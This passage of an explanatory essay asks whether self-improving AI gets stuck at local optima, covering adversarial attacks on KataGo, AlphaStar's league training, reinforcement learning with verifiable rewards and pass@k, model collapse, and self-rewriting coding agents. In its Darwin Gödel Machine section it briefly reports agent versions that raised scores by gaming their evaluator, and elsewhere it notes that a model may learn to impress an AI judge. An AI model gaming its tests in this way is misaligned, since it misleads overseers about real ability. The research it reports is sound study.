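KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with looping groups. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 visits. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own method, with more training and more positions. The second was a nine-round arms race, in which KataGo trained against the latest attacker and the attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. The third replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly.

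New attackers beat all the defended programs:

| Defended program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four attacks in the table used looping groups, with loops of different sizes and different stones inside them. People can see that these are variations on one idea and find them about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo had to learn them more or less separately. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without loops, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rules then prevent it from capturing one back. That attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version, but at only 512 visits.

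The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research by the non-profit FAR.AI, reports that the attacker with a 65% win rate in the table won only 27% of games when KataGo searched 16 times as much. A separate attacker beat the survivor of the arms race in 81% of games at 512 visits but in only 4% at 4,096. Three of the networks from the arms race seemed especially robust until the last attacker beat them all. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had got stuck in local optima. A system can therefore seem to have no weaknesses because the program looking for them is stuck.

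In the podcast conversation that Go Magic adapted, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, because people have added many more examples. But he still considers the underlying problem unsolved. Part of the cause is a rule of thumb about eyes, the enclosed empty points that protect a group from capture. An eye is usually false, meaning it will not protect the group, if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. The rule fails for some groups that form loops. Beginners make the same mistake but usually understand the exception once someone explains it. A network needs examples, and there are too many combinations of loops, eyes and nearby groups to cover them all.

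A different network design may help. Ju, Wu and colleagues alternated KataGo-style layers with transformer layers in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025). In 24 of Wang and colleagues' games, this reduced the estimated probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. Self-play cannot be the only cause of the weakness, because their networks learned from human games instead, where looping groups are also rare.

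In 2026, KataGo's developers released their own transformer-based networks. *Transformers are here*, by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that these networks misread complicated fights less often. That is encouraging, but it is not evidence of how they handle an opponent trained to exploit them. Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer was also strong in ordinary games but still lost to attacks involving looping groups.

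### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind had already met a similar problem in StarCraft II, a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time. StarCraft strategies can beat one another in a cycle, as EURISKO's fleets did. A program that plays only against itself may cycle through them, forgetting how to beat old strategies as it learns to beat new ones. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), DeepMind's paper on its program AlphaStar, describes discovering new strategies through simple self-play as intractable.

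AlphaStar therefore trained in a league of many programs. The main agents were trained to beat all the others. Other programs, called exploiters, were trained only to find weaknesses, either in the current main agents or shared by the whole league. DeepMind reset the exploiters from time to time so that they would try different strategies. DeepMind (2019) compares them to friends who help a player improve by exposing the player's flaws instead of trying to win as many games as possible. In landscape terms, the exploiters changed the evaluator, so a main agent with a hidden weakness could no longer score well just because its opponents shared it.

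AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level with all three StarCraft II races and ranked above 99.8% of active human players. But league training exposes only the weaknesses that its exploiter agents find. Jane Street's post suggests that AlphaStar fell short of clearly superhuman play because it explored too little and its models performed poorly in unfamiliar situations, and that Go programs have blind spots for much the same reasons.

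Tseng and colleagues ran an arms race that resembled a small league with one exploiter at a time. Every attacker in it used some version of the looping group, and finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. A full league for Go might produce more varied attacks, but it would have to find them with much less computing power.

### A trap or missing experience?

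Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play may leave a program "stuck in local equilibria". KataGo seems to have been on something closer to a plateau than a peak. A better program was possible, since one that could judge looping groups correctly would have beaten it. But judging them slightly better would have done KataGo little harm and almost no good, because its opponents hardly ever attacked such groups. The plateau resulted from the opponents it faced. When the developers added looping groups to its training, KataGo got better at judging them and stayed strong at ordinary Go.

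An earlier experiment also points to missing experience. A famous Go problem from 1713, the 120th in the collection *Igo Hatsuyōron*, has such unusual shapes that KataGo and other strong programs analyzed it poorly. In 2019, Wu trained KataGo for a week with about 70% of its self-play games starting from positions in the problem. The rest were ordinary games, to preserve its general strength. He did not give KataGo any data on which moves people thought were best. It rediscovered most of the surprising moves that people had found and suggested three new ones, which changed the likely result from a win for Black by 3 points to a win for White by 1 or 2. KataGo had analyzed the problem poorly because ordinary self-play had never produced positions like it, not because a valley stood in the way.

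That experiment covered a single problem, but looping groups are difficult because lessons from one loop transfer poorly to others. A reader commenting on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* described two possibilities. KataGo might almost have the right concept, with one or two bugs that more training would fix, or it might have so many errors that someone can always train a new attacker. The results so far look more like the second, although each new attack tends to be harder to find and less reliable against deep search.

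A more informative test would train KataGo on loops up to a certain size and then test it on larger ones, while tracking its strength at ordinary Go. If it steadily got better at the larger loops without getting worse at anything else, it had only lacked experience. If it had to become weaker before it could learn the general rule, it had been at a local optimum. If it never learned the rule, however many examples it saw, the most likely cause would be the design of the network or the training method.

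The test should include a fresh network that trains on the same mixture of games from the beginning. If the fresh network learned the general rule and the experienced one did not, KataGo's earlier training would be the obstacle, as Minsky's investment principle predicts. The experiments by Tseng and colleagues leave this open because their defended versions of KataGo all started from networks that already played superhuman Go, and the vision transformer, which started from scratch, learned only from games against itself.

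## Does training on checkable tasks produce narrow ability that stops growing?

KataGo could learn from its own games because the rules of Go determine who won each one. Language models can practise similarly on any problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a coding task with automatic tests. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. It is a large part of how they turned chatbots into "reasoning models" that work through a problem at length before answering.

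The method seems to let a model improve itself. The model tries problems, a checker marks its answers, training makes the correct ones more likely, and the stronger model can go on to harder problems. But this needs a checker, so a model might get much better at mathematics and code while its judgement about people or research stayed the same. That would be an example of Chalmers's correlation obstacle. The model's progress in mathematics and code might also stop.

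### How the training works

In a common version called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and the checker gives each answer a score of 1 or 0. The training program then calculates an "advantage" for each answer:

advantage = (score − group's average score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If two answers in a group of eight are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6.

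If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a blind spot, because the problems a model never solves are the ones it most needs to learn from. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will get all eight answers wrong more than 99% of the time, so the problem is like a plateau in a landscape, with no slope to show which way is up.

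No program can reliably mark an essay, a business plan or a research proposal as right or wrong. *SARL* (2026) calls this a "bottleneck of verifiability" and proposes rewarding the structure of a model's reasoning instead of its answer. Developers can also use another language model as a judge, but the model in training may then learn to impress the judge instead of doing better work. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, concludes that self-training works where answers are checkable and degrades where they are not. It ranks evaluators from formal proof checkers down to a model's opinion of its own work, and reports that self-improvement is stronger where evaluators are more reliable.

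### One attempt or many

Suppose that before training, a model has a 10% chance of solving each of a test's ten problems on any attempt. After training, it has an 80% chance on six of them and no chance on the other four. Its average score on a single attempt has risen from 10% to 48%, but it can no longer solve four problems that it could sometimes solve before.

Researchers detect such losses with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of solving a problem on one attempt is p, the chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In the example, the untrained model overtakes the trained one at nine attempts:

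| Attempts (k) | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 48% |
| 4 | 34% | 60% |
| 8 | 57% | 60% |
| 16 | 81% | 60% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 60% |

In practice p is unknown, so researchers collect n answers to each problem, count the c correct ones and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If two answers out of ten are right, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

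A high pass@256 matters for self-improvement, even though it is not much use to someone who wants one good answer. Further training can reinforce a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces it, and once in 256 attempts can be enough.

### The case that training adds nothing new

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained on checkable tasks. It used pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The tests covered mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, mostly with Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about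 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves on competition mathematics and tested it on problems it had not seen:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain on single attempts came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss at 256 attempts came later. But on MATH500, an easier test, pass@256 rose from 96.2% to 97.2% before falling to 95.4%.

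One base model, given many attempts, solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training helps a model find solutions it could already produce but does not teach it new ones.

Because a model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right number by luck, Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved on a school-level test. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. Results were similar for code, which is also hard to get right by guessing. Their evidence that the trained model's reasoning already existed in the base model is weaker, because one test, which measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions, covered only two problems.

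Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions, gave a different result. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored well above its base model no matter how many attempts both were given. The network could therefore have learned more than reinforcement learning had taught it, so if there was a ceiling, it came from the training method.

### Does longer training help?

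A few weeks later, a group at the chip company Nvidia replied with *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), which objected that earlier studies had stopped training after a few hundred steps and had relied on subjects such as mathematics, on which base models had already been heavily trained. The group trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for far longer, on a mixture of tasks that included logic puzzles. They reported that the resulting model solved some tasks that its base model failed no matter how many attempts it was given.

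In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), several of whom had also worked on ProRL, retested the ProRL models with many more attempts, up to 8,192 for mathematics and 16,384 for some puzzles. Out of 3,404 questions, the second ProRL model solved 48 that its base model never solved and failed on 175 that its base model solved at least once.

Both sides could find support in the puzzle results. On a hard graph-colouring task, the first ProRL model succeeded on 96% of first attempts and the base model on 12%, but with 2,048 attempts both solved everything. On three other kinds of puzzle, the ProRL model stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts tested. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, it solved 28% with one attempt and the base model solved 4%, but with 1,024 attempts it solved 30% and the base model solved 40%.

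Longer training did make some new problems solvable, so ProRL's claim holds to that extent. The losses were larger, although many may be problems that the base model solved only once in thousands of attempts. A user would never notice those losses, but they matter more for a training process that depends on rare successes.

ProRL's progress also flattened after about 3,000 steps. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried two ways to restart it. With the original 16 attempts per problem, another 134 hours of training raised the mathematics score only from 61.7 to 62.0. With 512 attempts per problem, 174 hours raised it to 63.0 and the programming score from 52.0 to 54.2. A solution that appears once in 1,000 attempts has a 40% chance of appearing in 512 attempts, but less than a 2% chance in 16. The plateau could therefore be passed, but a week of extra training on 64 powerful chips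 added only 1.3 points in mathematics. On a few tests, neither method brought steady gains.

### Problems at the right difficulty

Nobody knows exactly what a commercial model was trained on before reinforcement learning, so it is hard to tell whether a skill is new. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem by training very small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic word problems. Initial training included only problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning then improved pass@1 on such problems but not pass@128, consistent with what Yue and colleagues had found.

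By contrast, practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve occasionally, raised pass@128 on those problems and on harder ones with 15 to 20 operations. The gains disappeared when the practice problems were too easy or far too hard. This dependence on difficulty probably explains much of the dispute. Yue and colleagues tested models on mathematics and code that base models already knew well, while 39 of the 48 questions that the second ProRL model newly solved were outside mathematics.

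*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes that training perfects simple skills, which the model then combines into long chains of reasoning. If a problem needs 20 correct steps in a row and a model gets each step right 60% of the time, it will solve the problem about once in 27,000 attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises the rate to 95% per step, it will solve the problem 36% of the time. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it now regularly solves a problem it almost never solved before. Whether this counts as "sharpening" or "new ability" depends partly on how those terms are defined.

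Some of the remaining disagreement comes from how ability is measured. In *PRISM* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter model Granite-3.3 gradually learned to solve programming problems that it had initially failed 16 times out of 16. But a model with a 2% chance of solving a problem will fail 16 times in a row 72% of the time, so Granite could probably already solve some of these problems occasionally. Limits on answer length also affect the results, because a base model that rambles may reach the limit before it finishes. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) counts finishing more often and answering more reliably as separate gains, and finds that the training rarely enables a model to solve problems that the base model cannot solve at all.

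In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues found problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, showed it a stronger model's solutions to 20 of them, and then resumed reinforcement learning. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. That is a large effect for 60 worked solutions, but the method depends on a stronger teacher, which the best model doesn't have.

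### Losing variety

A checker rewards every correct solution equally, so once a model finds an approach that usually works, training tends to reinforce it and crowd out the others. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) tracked this in a model trained on puzzles. Over 20 training steps, the model solved more puzzles but proposed hypotheses and backtracked from dead ends 95–98% less often. Both habits are useful in difficult mathematics, where the first idea often fails. The pattern resembles Minsky's investment principle, in which old skills crowd out new ones.

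*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the fall in pass@k to borderline problems, which the base model solves only occasionally. Training commits the model to one approach, and it stops using the rare ones that worked. The paper's remedy protects these rare solutions but, according to the paper, does not produce any that the base model lacked.

Making a model's word choices more random does not restore the variety it lost in training. Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's randomness to match its base model's, and it still solved fewer problems than the base model when both had many attempts. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL's choices of individual words became slightly less predictable while its final answers became much more alike, which is possible because a model can word the same idea in many ways.

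A more promising remedy is to reward unusual solutions, much as novelty search does. In the puzzle experiment, a novelty bonus brought back hypothesising and backtracking. With 32 attempts per problem, the resulting model solved 36% of a set of very hard mathematics problems, compared with 29% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 23% before any reinforcement learning.

The newest evidence suggests that a model can become more accurate without losing so much variety. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 120 AIME problems. In 16 solutions to a problem, the base model used an average of 15.6 different openings, while the trained model used only 3.2 and nearly always started with "Alright". Forcing the base model to start with that word produced about a third of the training's gain.

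They then combined the two models. The base model wrote each solution, but wherever the trained model's first choice for the next word or word fragment differed from the base model's, they used the trained model's choice instead. This happened about 4% of the time.

| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 61.4% |
| Combination | 19.0% | 67.5% |

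The combination kept nearly all of the gain in accuracy and solved more problems with 256 attempts than the trained model did. Its lead over the base model could be due to chance, and running two models at once takes a lot of compute. Still, if accuracy can be gained this easily without losing variety, the loss looks like a side effect of current training methods rather than an unavoidable result of improvement.

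### Models that learn from their own output

In all these experiments, a checker decided which answers to reinforce. Training a model on its own text without a checker can badly degrade its output. The best-known demonstration is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used it to write replacements for them, trained the next model on the replacements, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval churches with a passage about jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

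The cause is a gradual loss of rare material. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions a particular fact, and each generation learns from 1,000 sentences written by the previous one. The first sample has a 37% chance of omitting the fact, and if it does, no later generation can recover it. Over time, common phrases replace rare ones and errors build up.

This result applies to an extreme procedure. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original data in each round, the models got only slightly worse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2024) shows that adding new generated data to the old data, instead of replacing it, also prevents collapse. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data each time makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate, the error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times its initial size.

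Checking the data also lets a model learn from better work than its predecessor typically produces. If a model gets 60% of multiplication problems right and a calculator removes its wrong answers, the next model trains only on correct ones. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng and colleagues, 2024) found that even an imperfect checker can be enough to prevent collapse, as long as it separates good examples from bad ones well enough.

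The computer scientist Hector Zenil gives the most general argument against closed self-training in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (2026). He derives two kinds of decay in a model whose share of fresh outside data shrinks towards zero. Limited samples steadily reduce the variety of its output, and without outside evidence its picture of the truth drifts at random. He also appeals to the data-processing inequality, a theorem which implies that processing a message cannot add information about its source. He extends the argument to reinforcement learning with imperfect checkers. As a remedy, he proposes methods that search for explicit programs and rules.

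Zenil's argument is convincing for facts about the world. A model can't learn whether a new drug works by rereading its own text. The argument is much weaker for skill, because a system can have information that it can't use until it does the necessary computation. The rules of Go fit on a page and, in principle, determine the best move in every position, yet programs became superhuman by playing millions of games under those rules. A model could similarly improve at mathematics by attempting proofs and testing them with a proof checker. The argument therefore rules out unlimited improvement in a system that learns only from its own unchecked text, but not in one that can run code, check proofs or do experiments.

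### Does the skill spread?

Training on one kind of checkable task often helps with another. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), a base model trained only on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth scored 68.4% on MATH500. An instruction-tuned version scored 69.0% without the puzzle training. But training on a single type of puzzle often made models worse at programming, so training on one skill can weaken even a closely related one.

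Zhang, Neubig and Yue used artificial arithmetic stories to study when skills transfer, setting the same kinds of calculation in two fictional worlds. Skills learned through reinforcement learning carried over to the second world if that world had made up at least 1% of the model's early training, but not if it had made up 0.1% or less. The training data of large language models covers almost every profession, so the models may already have the small amount of exposure needed for transfer. But going from arithmetic to advising a client whose real aims are unclear is a much bigger change than giving an arithmetic problem a new setting.

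Language models have improved at work that a program can't grade, not only at mathematics and code. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), professionals in 44 occupations compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which, on tasks such as legal briefs and nursing care plans. According to OpenAI, GPT-5, released in August 2025, matched or beat the expert 38.8% of the time, and GPT-5.2, released that December, did so 70.9% of the time. This improvement may not have spread from training on mathematics and code, because developers also train models on expert examples and human ratings.

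Other evidence is less encouraging. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which nine language models revised their own literary translations. The revisions mostly improved fluency, style and terminology, but did much less to make the translations faithful to the original. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert observes that the quality of models' writing has mostly levelled off, which he attributes to readers' conflicting preferences. If readers disagree about what good writing is, more training cannot satisfy all of them.

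Researchers are also trying to train judgement directly. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) presents a model trained to propose research ideas, and three language models judged its proposals. One example task was to suggest a follow-up to Wu and colleagues' paper on the limits of reinforcement learning. Approval from three language models is weak evidence that an idea is good, since they may share the same tastes and mistakes. A better test is whether the research succeeds, but that can take years to find out.

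### Is data for uncheckable work the bottleneck?

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* sets out both sides of this question. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that much of the skill in AI research exists only in people's heads or depends on experiments that nobody has run. He expects that even if every employee of a chip manufacturer wore a camera and narrated the job, collecting the recordings would take months, the first attempt to use them would fail, and the delays would add up to years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training tasks for AI developers, says the work depends on a few experts. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects models to need enormous numbers of expert demonstrations in every field.

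Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought expects AI systems to become more efficient learners instead. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, far less than a self-driving car needs, which shows that much better learning methods are possible. A system with such a method would need only a few examples from each new profession. Davidson also expects AI companies to solve much of the problem with money, and they already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data.

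Reed has the stronger case for the near future, because current models do not learn like teenagers and nobody has shown how to make them do so. But his argument implies that progress will be delayed, not that it will stop. Companies can keep paying experts to write tasks and grade answers, and each new set of examples lets them train models on another kind of work. Progress will be slowest where results take longest to arrive. For example, a program can test code in seconds, but a company may need a decade to find out whether its strategy worked.

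### A trap, a slower slope or a choice?

Within mathematics and code, the evidence suggests that progress slows more than it gets stuck. Ordinary training stalls, but more attempts per problem and better-chosen problems can restart progress, and neither requires the model to get worse first. An automated system could make both changes itself. The model is closer to being stuck if training has already removed the rare solutions that later progress depends on. Even then, developers who kept the base model can go back to it, as Zhang, Lu and colleagues did when they combined it with the trained model.

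AI training produces narrow ability largely because developers choose to concentrate on mathematics and code. Checking answers in these subjects is cheap, but developers can pay for other kinds of feedback if they think the results are worth the cost. A self-improving system that accepted only changes with a measurable benefit in mathematics or code would keep the same narrow focus, and its other abilities could stay at the same level indefinitely.

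For recursive self-improvement, the important question is how much of AI research is easy to check. Some of it is, such as testing whether a change makes a program faster or lowers a model's prediction error. Interconnects predicts that AI agents will automate much of this work, but doubts that success on single measures will carry over to building a leading model, where researchers have to make many ideas work together without damaging abilities that nobody is measuring.

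## Do AI programs that rewrite their own code get stuck?

Computer code is some of the easiest work to check, so researchers have used it to test self-improvement directly. Since 2025, several groups have built coding agents, which are language models that can read, write and run programs, and had them modify their own code. These agents change their scaffold, meaning the code, prompts and tools around the model, but in most experiments the model's weights stay fixed.

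### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe an AI program that rewrites its own code. They also report what happened when they removed parts of the system, which is more useful for the question of local maxima. The system is partly named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. The new system tests each change instead.

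The first agent consisted of the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two tools. One tool ran commands. The other could display a whole file or overwrite it, but could not change a single line. Each round had four steps:

1. The system draws a parent from an archive, which at first contains only the original agent.
2. A second model reads the records of the parent's tests and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
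4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code, and another 140 if it does very well.

Every agent that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. The chance that an agent becomes a parent is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where a is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. After nine working children its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as that of a childless agent that solves only 20% of the tasks. The rule therefore favours good agents but keeps returning to neglected ones, whereas Perry's program in the 1980s worked only from its latest upgrade.

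Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds, which took about two weeks on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects. The best agent solved 50% of the tasks, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on a sample of 50 tasks, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. The higher final score on the sample is probably partly luck, since the system used that sample to choose its best agent.

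The new features, which would be familiar to any programmer, let the agents view selected lines, replace a specific piece of text, and write several solutions for a model to choose from. In a side experiment, some versions raised their scores by gaming their evaluator, without fixing the problem the test was supposed to measure.

### What happened without the archive

Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three reduced versions:

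| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes all the modifications | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modifies the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version in the last row gained only 3 points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot. It built on its newest agent even when that agent was worse than the one before, and it could not return to an earlier one, so a single bad change held back everything that followed. Its small gains are not evidence of a local maximum, because it was not selecting for improvement.

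The version that always modified its best agent is a much better test, because it does climb. It ended about 10 points below the full system on SWE-bench and 8 points below it on Polyglot. The ancestry of the full system's best SWE-bench agent suggests why. At rounds 4 and 56, an agent in that line scored lower than its parent, yet its descendants later beat every earlier agent. Always modifying the top scorer would have meant abandoning both agents, whereas the full system's archive let it build on them and so cross two valleys in the landscape.

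Some of those valleys may be measurement error. If an agent can solve 40% of such tasks, its score on a 60-task test has a standard deviation of about 6 points, so a dip of a few points could be chance. The difference on Polyglot is harder to attribute to chance, because three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The climber may also have been slower rather than stuck, and 80 rounds are too few to tell.

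The third row tests whether the process is recursive. This version kept the archive, but the original agent made all the modifications, so better agents could not use their skills to make further improvements. It improved at first but soon slowed down, and only 32.5% of its new agents could still edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full system. The full system's improved agents were apparently better at improving agents, as Good's argument requires. But they could not change the archive or the rule for choosing parents, so the part of the system that protected it from local maxima never improved.

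### Judging an agent by its descendants

If the best agents sometimes descend from mediocre ones, an agent's own score is a poor guide to which line to develop. This is the main finding behind the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which a group at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology introduced in 2025. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the name refers to Huxley's notion of a clade, an ancestor and all its descendants. The system judges an agent by the record of its whole clade.

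Consider a small family tree:

- Agent A solves 6 of 10 tasks, and its two children solve 5 and 4.
- Agent B solves 4 of 10 tasks, and its two children solve 7 and 8.

Judged by its own score, A is the better parent, but A's family has solved 15 of 30 tasks and B's has solved 19 of 30. A seems to be near the top of a low hill, and B at the foot of a higher one. The Huxley-Gödel Machine draws a random number for each family, usually close to the family's success rate, and develops the agent whose family has the highest number. Between A and B alone, with the simplest settings, it would pick B about 85% of the time. Picking A the rest of the time protects it from being misled by a few lucky tests.

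According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the system's creators proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing exactly how productive each clade will be is enough to simulate Schmidhuber's machine. A real system lacks this knowledge. It can judge a clade only by the descendants produced so far, and an agent with no children only by that agent's own score.

The Darwin and Huxley machines show the agent a record of one failed task at a time. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a strong successor, adds two kinds of comparison. An agent can look for a pattern across its attempts at different tasks, or it can study how an agent from another branch approached the same task and adapt what worked. The second kind lets a branch acquire a useful habit without repeating the steps that led to it.

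The Huxley and Mendel machines used the same frozen 35-billion-parameter model and had the same budget of 200 task attempts and 24 new agents. On a sample of Polyglot tasks, the Huxley machine raised the score from 50.8% to 77.9%, and the Mendel machine raised it to 93.2%. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley machine raised the score from 68.3% to 73.3%, and the Mendel machine raised it to 78.3%, a difference of only three tasks between the two machines.

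Small differences like that may be luck. When Liu and colleagues removed the comparisons between branches, the Mendel machine scored 74.6% on Polyglot, slightly below the Huxley machine, which uses neither kind of comparison. The complete version's 15-point lead is more convincing, and its improvements also carried over better to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test. There, the agent that the Huxley machine had developed on Polyglot scored 13.3%, below the original agent's 16.7%, while the Mendel machine's agent scored 26.7%.

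Liu and colleagues also prove that their comparisons speed up the search in a simplified model, in which each feature of an agent is either right or wrong. Correcting a wrong feature never does harm in this model, so the landscape has a single peak, and the proof doesn't show whether the comparisons help a search escape from a local maximum.

### When the model and scaffold depend on each other

A system that can change its weights as well as its scaffold has more possible changes to try. In *CoEvoBench*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading AI models to act as researchers and improve a small agent in this way. Each had 24 hours, four graphics chips and $100 to spend on a teacher model. In the runs that made progress, the first version the AI researcher tested typically delivered about three quarters of the total gain. It was the largest single gain in 25 of the 28 runs the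 team reviewed and found free of integrity problems.

The longest run tested 16 versions. After quick early gains, only two versions set new records, and both times the AI researcher had revised the scaffold and then retrained the model to suit it. A run on AppWorld, which tests how well a model uses apps, shows why the retraining mattered. At first, the trained weights solved five more tasks than the untrained ones. After the scaffold was revised, the same trained weights solved four fewer than the untrained ones. Once retrained under the new scaffold, they solved four more.

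Xiao and colleagues then swapped parts between systems. These are the average scores on a test of using tools and memory:

| | AI researcher's scaffold | Reference scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Weights trained by the AI researcher | 15.7% | 3.4% |
| Standard instruction-tuned weights | 8.9% | 26.8% |

Starting from the top left, replacing either part alone lowers the score, but replacing both raises it by 11 points. This is a measured example of the trap illustrated earlier with the memory and planner. The trap did not occur on the other four benchmarks, because replacing the weights alone raised the score. Even on this benchmark, the AppWorld episode suggests that retraining the AI researcher's weights for the reference scaffold might have provided a way out, but nobody tried it.

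The same dependence appears in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its best Polyglot agent was developed using OpenAI's o3-mini. When Zhang and colleagues replaced o3-mini with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent scored 36.8%, barely above the 35.6% that the original scaffold scored with Claude. Much of what the system had discovered was apparently how to get the most out of o3-mini.

### Four rounds of automated training

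In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) had AI agents improve how a model learns, rather than the scaffold. The agents trained Nvidia's 30-billion-parameter Nemotron to do well in a public competition on logic puzzles. In each round, eight agents started from the same human-checked training setup. One repeated the standard recipe to measure random variation, and seven tried different changes to the data or training method. Another agent then read the results and wrote the plan for the next round.

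| Round | Internal score | Competition score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In round 3, the agents did much better on the equation puzzles in the internal test. The overall internal score jumped, but the competition score barely moved. When they gave equation puzzles less weight in training, the internal score on those puzzles fell but the competition score did not. The plan for round 4 was therefore to try changes that might lower the internal score but raise the competition score. The result was a competition score of 0.86, just below the best human entry's 0.87, and eighth place among roughly 4,000 entries.

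A system that relied only on its internal test would have got stuck, because the faulty test would have led it to keep the model from round 3 and reject the better one from round 4. Shi and colleagues are partly right to regard the change of plan as a discovery by the system. The agents worked out what was wrong with the internal test, but the outside competition score made it possible for them to notice the problem. People had also written rules telling the planning agent to treat the competition score as authoritative and to watch for a gap between the two scores.

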